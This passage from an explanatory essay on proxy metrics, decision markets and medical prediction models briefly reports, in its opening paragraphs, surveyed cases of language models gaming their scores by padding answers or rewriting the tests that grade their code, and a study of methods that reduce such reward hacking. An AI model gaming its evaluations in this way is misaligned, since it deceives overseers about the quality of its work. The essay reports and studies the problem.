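The rise and fall still happens with newer systems, though not everywhere. In the 2026 experiment by Yu, Wu and Block, accuracy on school mathematics fell once a system had too many answers to choose from, while Gui and colleagues found such failures to be rare and confined to writing code. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey many reports of language models exploiting their scores, from padding answers to rewriting the tests that grade their code. To connect these reports, the survey hypothesizes that a score treats many different behaviors as equal, and that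 stronger optimization finds the one that takes the least effort. The lodger clause exploits a flaw of this kind. Rewriting a test, however, requires an agent that can act, so a trader who only places bets would need help from someone who can tamper with the measurement, like whoever may have heated the Paris sensor.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) tests a method that reduces a reward where it is uncertain, as measured by disagreement among an agent's value estimates or among simulated human raters. In small grid worlds, this cut exploitation by up to 93.6%. The method relies on the reward being most wrong where it is most uncertain. Traders who had read the lodger clause would be certain of its effect on income, so the method would not adjust the housing bill's price.

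*CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of better information when the score has no such flaw. It simulates a financial market that is about to crash, and a language model has to choose between forcing indebted investors to sell early and posting a standing offer to buy. In one condition the model decides from an initial description, and in the other it can first try out interventions on a laboratory copy of the market. The simulator then runs both options in a separate copy and records the loss from choosing the worse one.

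Across 24 new markets, access to the laboratory cut the average loss from 8.88 to 3.79 for a model called Luna. The 95% interval for the improvement ran from 1.0 to 9.5, so its size is uncertain. Luna was the only model with complete results in the main study, but in an exploratory study all four models did better with the laboratory. The laboratory corresponds to better forecasters, and the simulator's score is both the metric and the measure of welfare. Lu and colleagues also made the laboratory more realistic by letting traders' strategies evolve, as they do in the market used for scoring, but could not establish that this improved decisions further.

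Better information cut losses by more than half when the score was the goal itself. In the COVID test, where the score left out part of the goal, better information slightly lowered welfare. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but both results are what we would expect from the proxy gap.

### Two warnings from medicine

Hospitals already use predictions to decide who gets scarce help. A 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Hospitals wanted to help the patients with the greatest health needs, but such programs often predict future health costs instead, as *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* explains. Black patients in the United States have tended to get less care than equally ill white patients and therefore cost less, so the algorithm gave them lower risk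 scores.

Here, the algorithm corresponds to the forecaster, cost to the metric, and help for the people who most need it to welfare. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* cites Obermeyer and colleagues' estimate that removing the bias would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one academic medical center and cautioned that other uses of it might give different results. They later developed a fairer version.

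Nobody varied the algorithm's accuracy, but we can calculate the effect in a simple case. Two patients compete for one place, which goes to the one with the higher forecast cost. The first will cost $10,000. The second is sicker but will cost $6,000, because she struggles to get appointments. If each forecast has a random error with a standard deviation of $4,000, the second patient gets the place 24% of the time. If better forecasting reduces that to $1,000, she gets it 0.2% of the time. Among patients with equal access to care, however, more accurate cost forecasts would help find the sickest. The overall effect depends on how much of the variation in cost comes from illness and how much from access. The remedy is to use a metric that tracks illness better than cost does.

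The other warning concerns forecasts of something people actually care about. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients and still show good discrimination afterward, meaning that it separates patients who do badly from patients who do well.

Suppose a hospital treats two groups of 100 patients each. With treatment, 60 survive in group A and 30 in group B. Without it, only 10 in group B would survive. A model trained on past patients correctly predicts survival rates of 60% and 30%. The hospital then treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 40%.

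| | Survivors in A | Survivors in B | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 60 | 30 | 0.65 |
| After the model | 60 | 10 | 0.77 |

The discrimination figures give the chance that a random survivor has a better score than a random patient who died, counting ties as half. The model appears to have improved even though twenty more people die. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar hypothetical case in which doctors withhold an artificial lung from anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. *From algorithms to action* argues that current guidelines for validating cancer models don't catch the problem.

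The hospital would notice a problem if it compared the predicted 30% with the actual 10%. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model's probabilities are right both before and after the hospital adopts it, the model is useless for making decisions, because it hasn't changed anyone's outcome. Here, survival in group B could have stayed at 30% only if withholding treatment had made no difference.

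This is a formal result, not a trial, and it doesn't show proxy damage because survival is both the metric and the goal. As in the earlier festival example, the forecast is correct but answers the wrong question. Doctors need to know how much treatment improves survival, and in group B it does so by 20 percentage points. A decision market would be less prone to this mistake because it prices each option separately, and good traders would put survival in group B at 30% with treatment and 10% without. But if the hospital always treated group B, the no-treatment contract would never pay out.

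### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied the accuracy of traders in a decision market and measured welfare separately from the metric. Optimism's trial had traders and a metric but did not measure welfare. Pan and colleagues measured both the metric and welfare, but had no market. *Condorcet Markets* (2023) relates the quality of decisions based on a market's price to the accuracy of the traders' information. But it is a theoretical paper in which one of two options is correct by assumption, so there is no proxy gap.

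The tools for such an experiment already exist. An epidemic simulator could run every policy on a list of 100 and record the metric and welfare for each. AI agents would then trade contracts on the metric. Galanis has built software that automatically creates markets for different teams of agents, shows each agent how a trade would move the price, and saves every trade. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) reports on markets in which ten GPT-5.2 agents each started with $10,000 and a private signal. The experimenters left out very cautious agents because they hardly traded in pilot runs.

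The researcher would vary accuracy by giving each agent an estimate of every policy's metric and changing the size of the random error. Agents don't always trade on what they know, so the researcher would have to measure accuracy from the final prices. After each round, the researcher would record the welfare of the policy with the highest price. The proxy damage would be the shortfall in welfare compared with a matching market on welfare, where agents get equally noisy signals. The simulator could also show the results of doing nothing and of choosing a policy at random.

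According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), adopting the highest-priced option doesn't always give traders a reason to bet honestly. Suppose contract A is worth $70 and trades at $70, while contract B is worth $65 and trades at $50. A trader who buys B until its price reaches $65 earns nothing, because A is still adopted and her trades are voided. If each contract she buys raises the price by $1, she can instead buy 21 and push B to $71. If nobody trades after her, the city adopts B, the worse policy, and she makes about $95.

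A rule that sometimes picks another option at random can restore the incentive to forecast honestly. In a simulation, the researcher can avoid the problem more simply by running every policy and paying out on every contract. A second version could follow the usual rule of paying out only on the adopted policy, to show how much that rule changes the result.

The most useful variation would separately control agents' accuracy in predicting ordinary effects and unusual ones. In the loophole model, better predictions of ordinary effects raise welfare, while better predictions of unusual effects can lower it. The researcher should also try a metric for which welfare keeps rising as the metric rises, since better forecasts ought to help there at every level of accuracy.

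The experiment wouldn't need to be large. With 100 proposals and the parabola's sharpest bend, c = 0.5, moving from the accuracy that maximizes welfare to perfect forecasts lowers welfare by 0.80. About a dozen lists at each level of accuracy would give an 80% chance of detecting that loss. With c = 0.3 the loss is 0.09, and the same chance of detecting it would require roughly 130 lists at each level. At $1.40 per forecast, which is what the best tournament entrants spent per question, forecasting every proposal on those 130 lists once would cost about $18,000.
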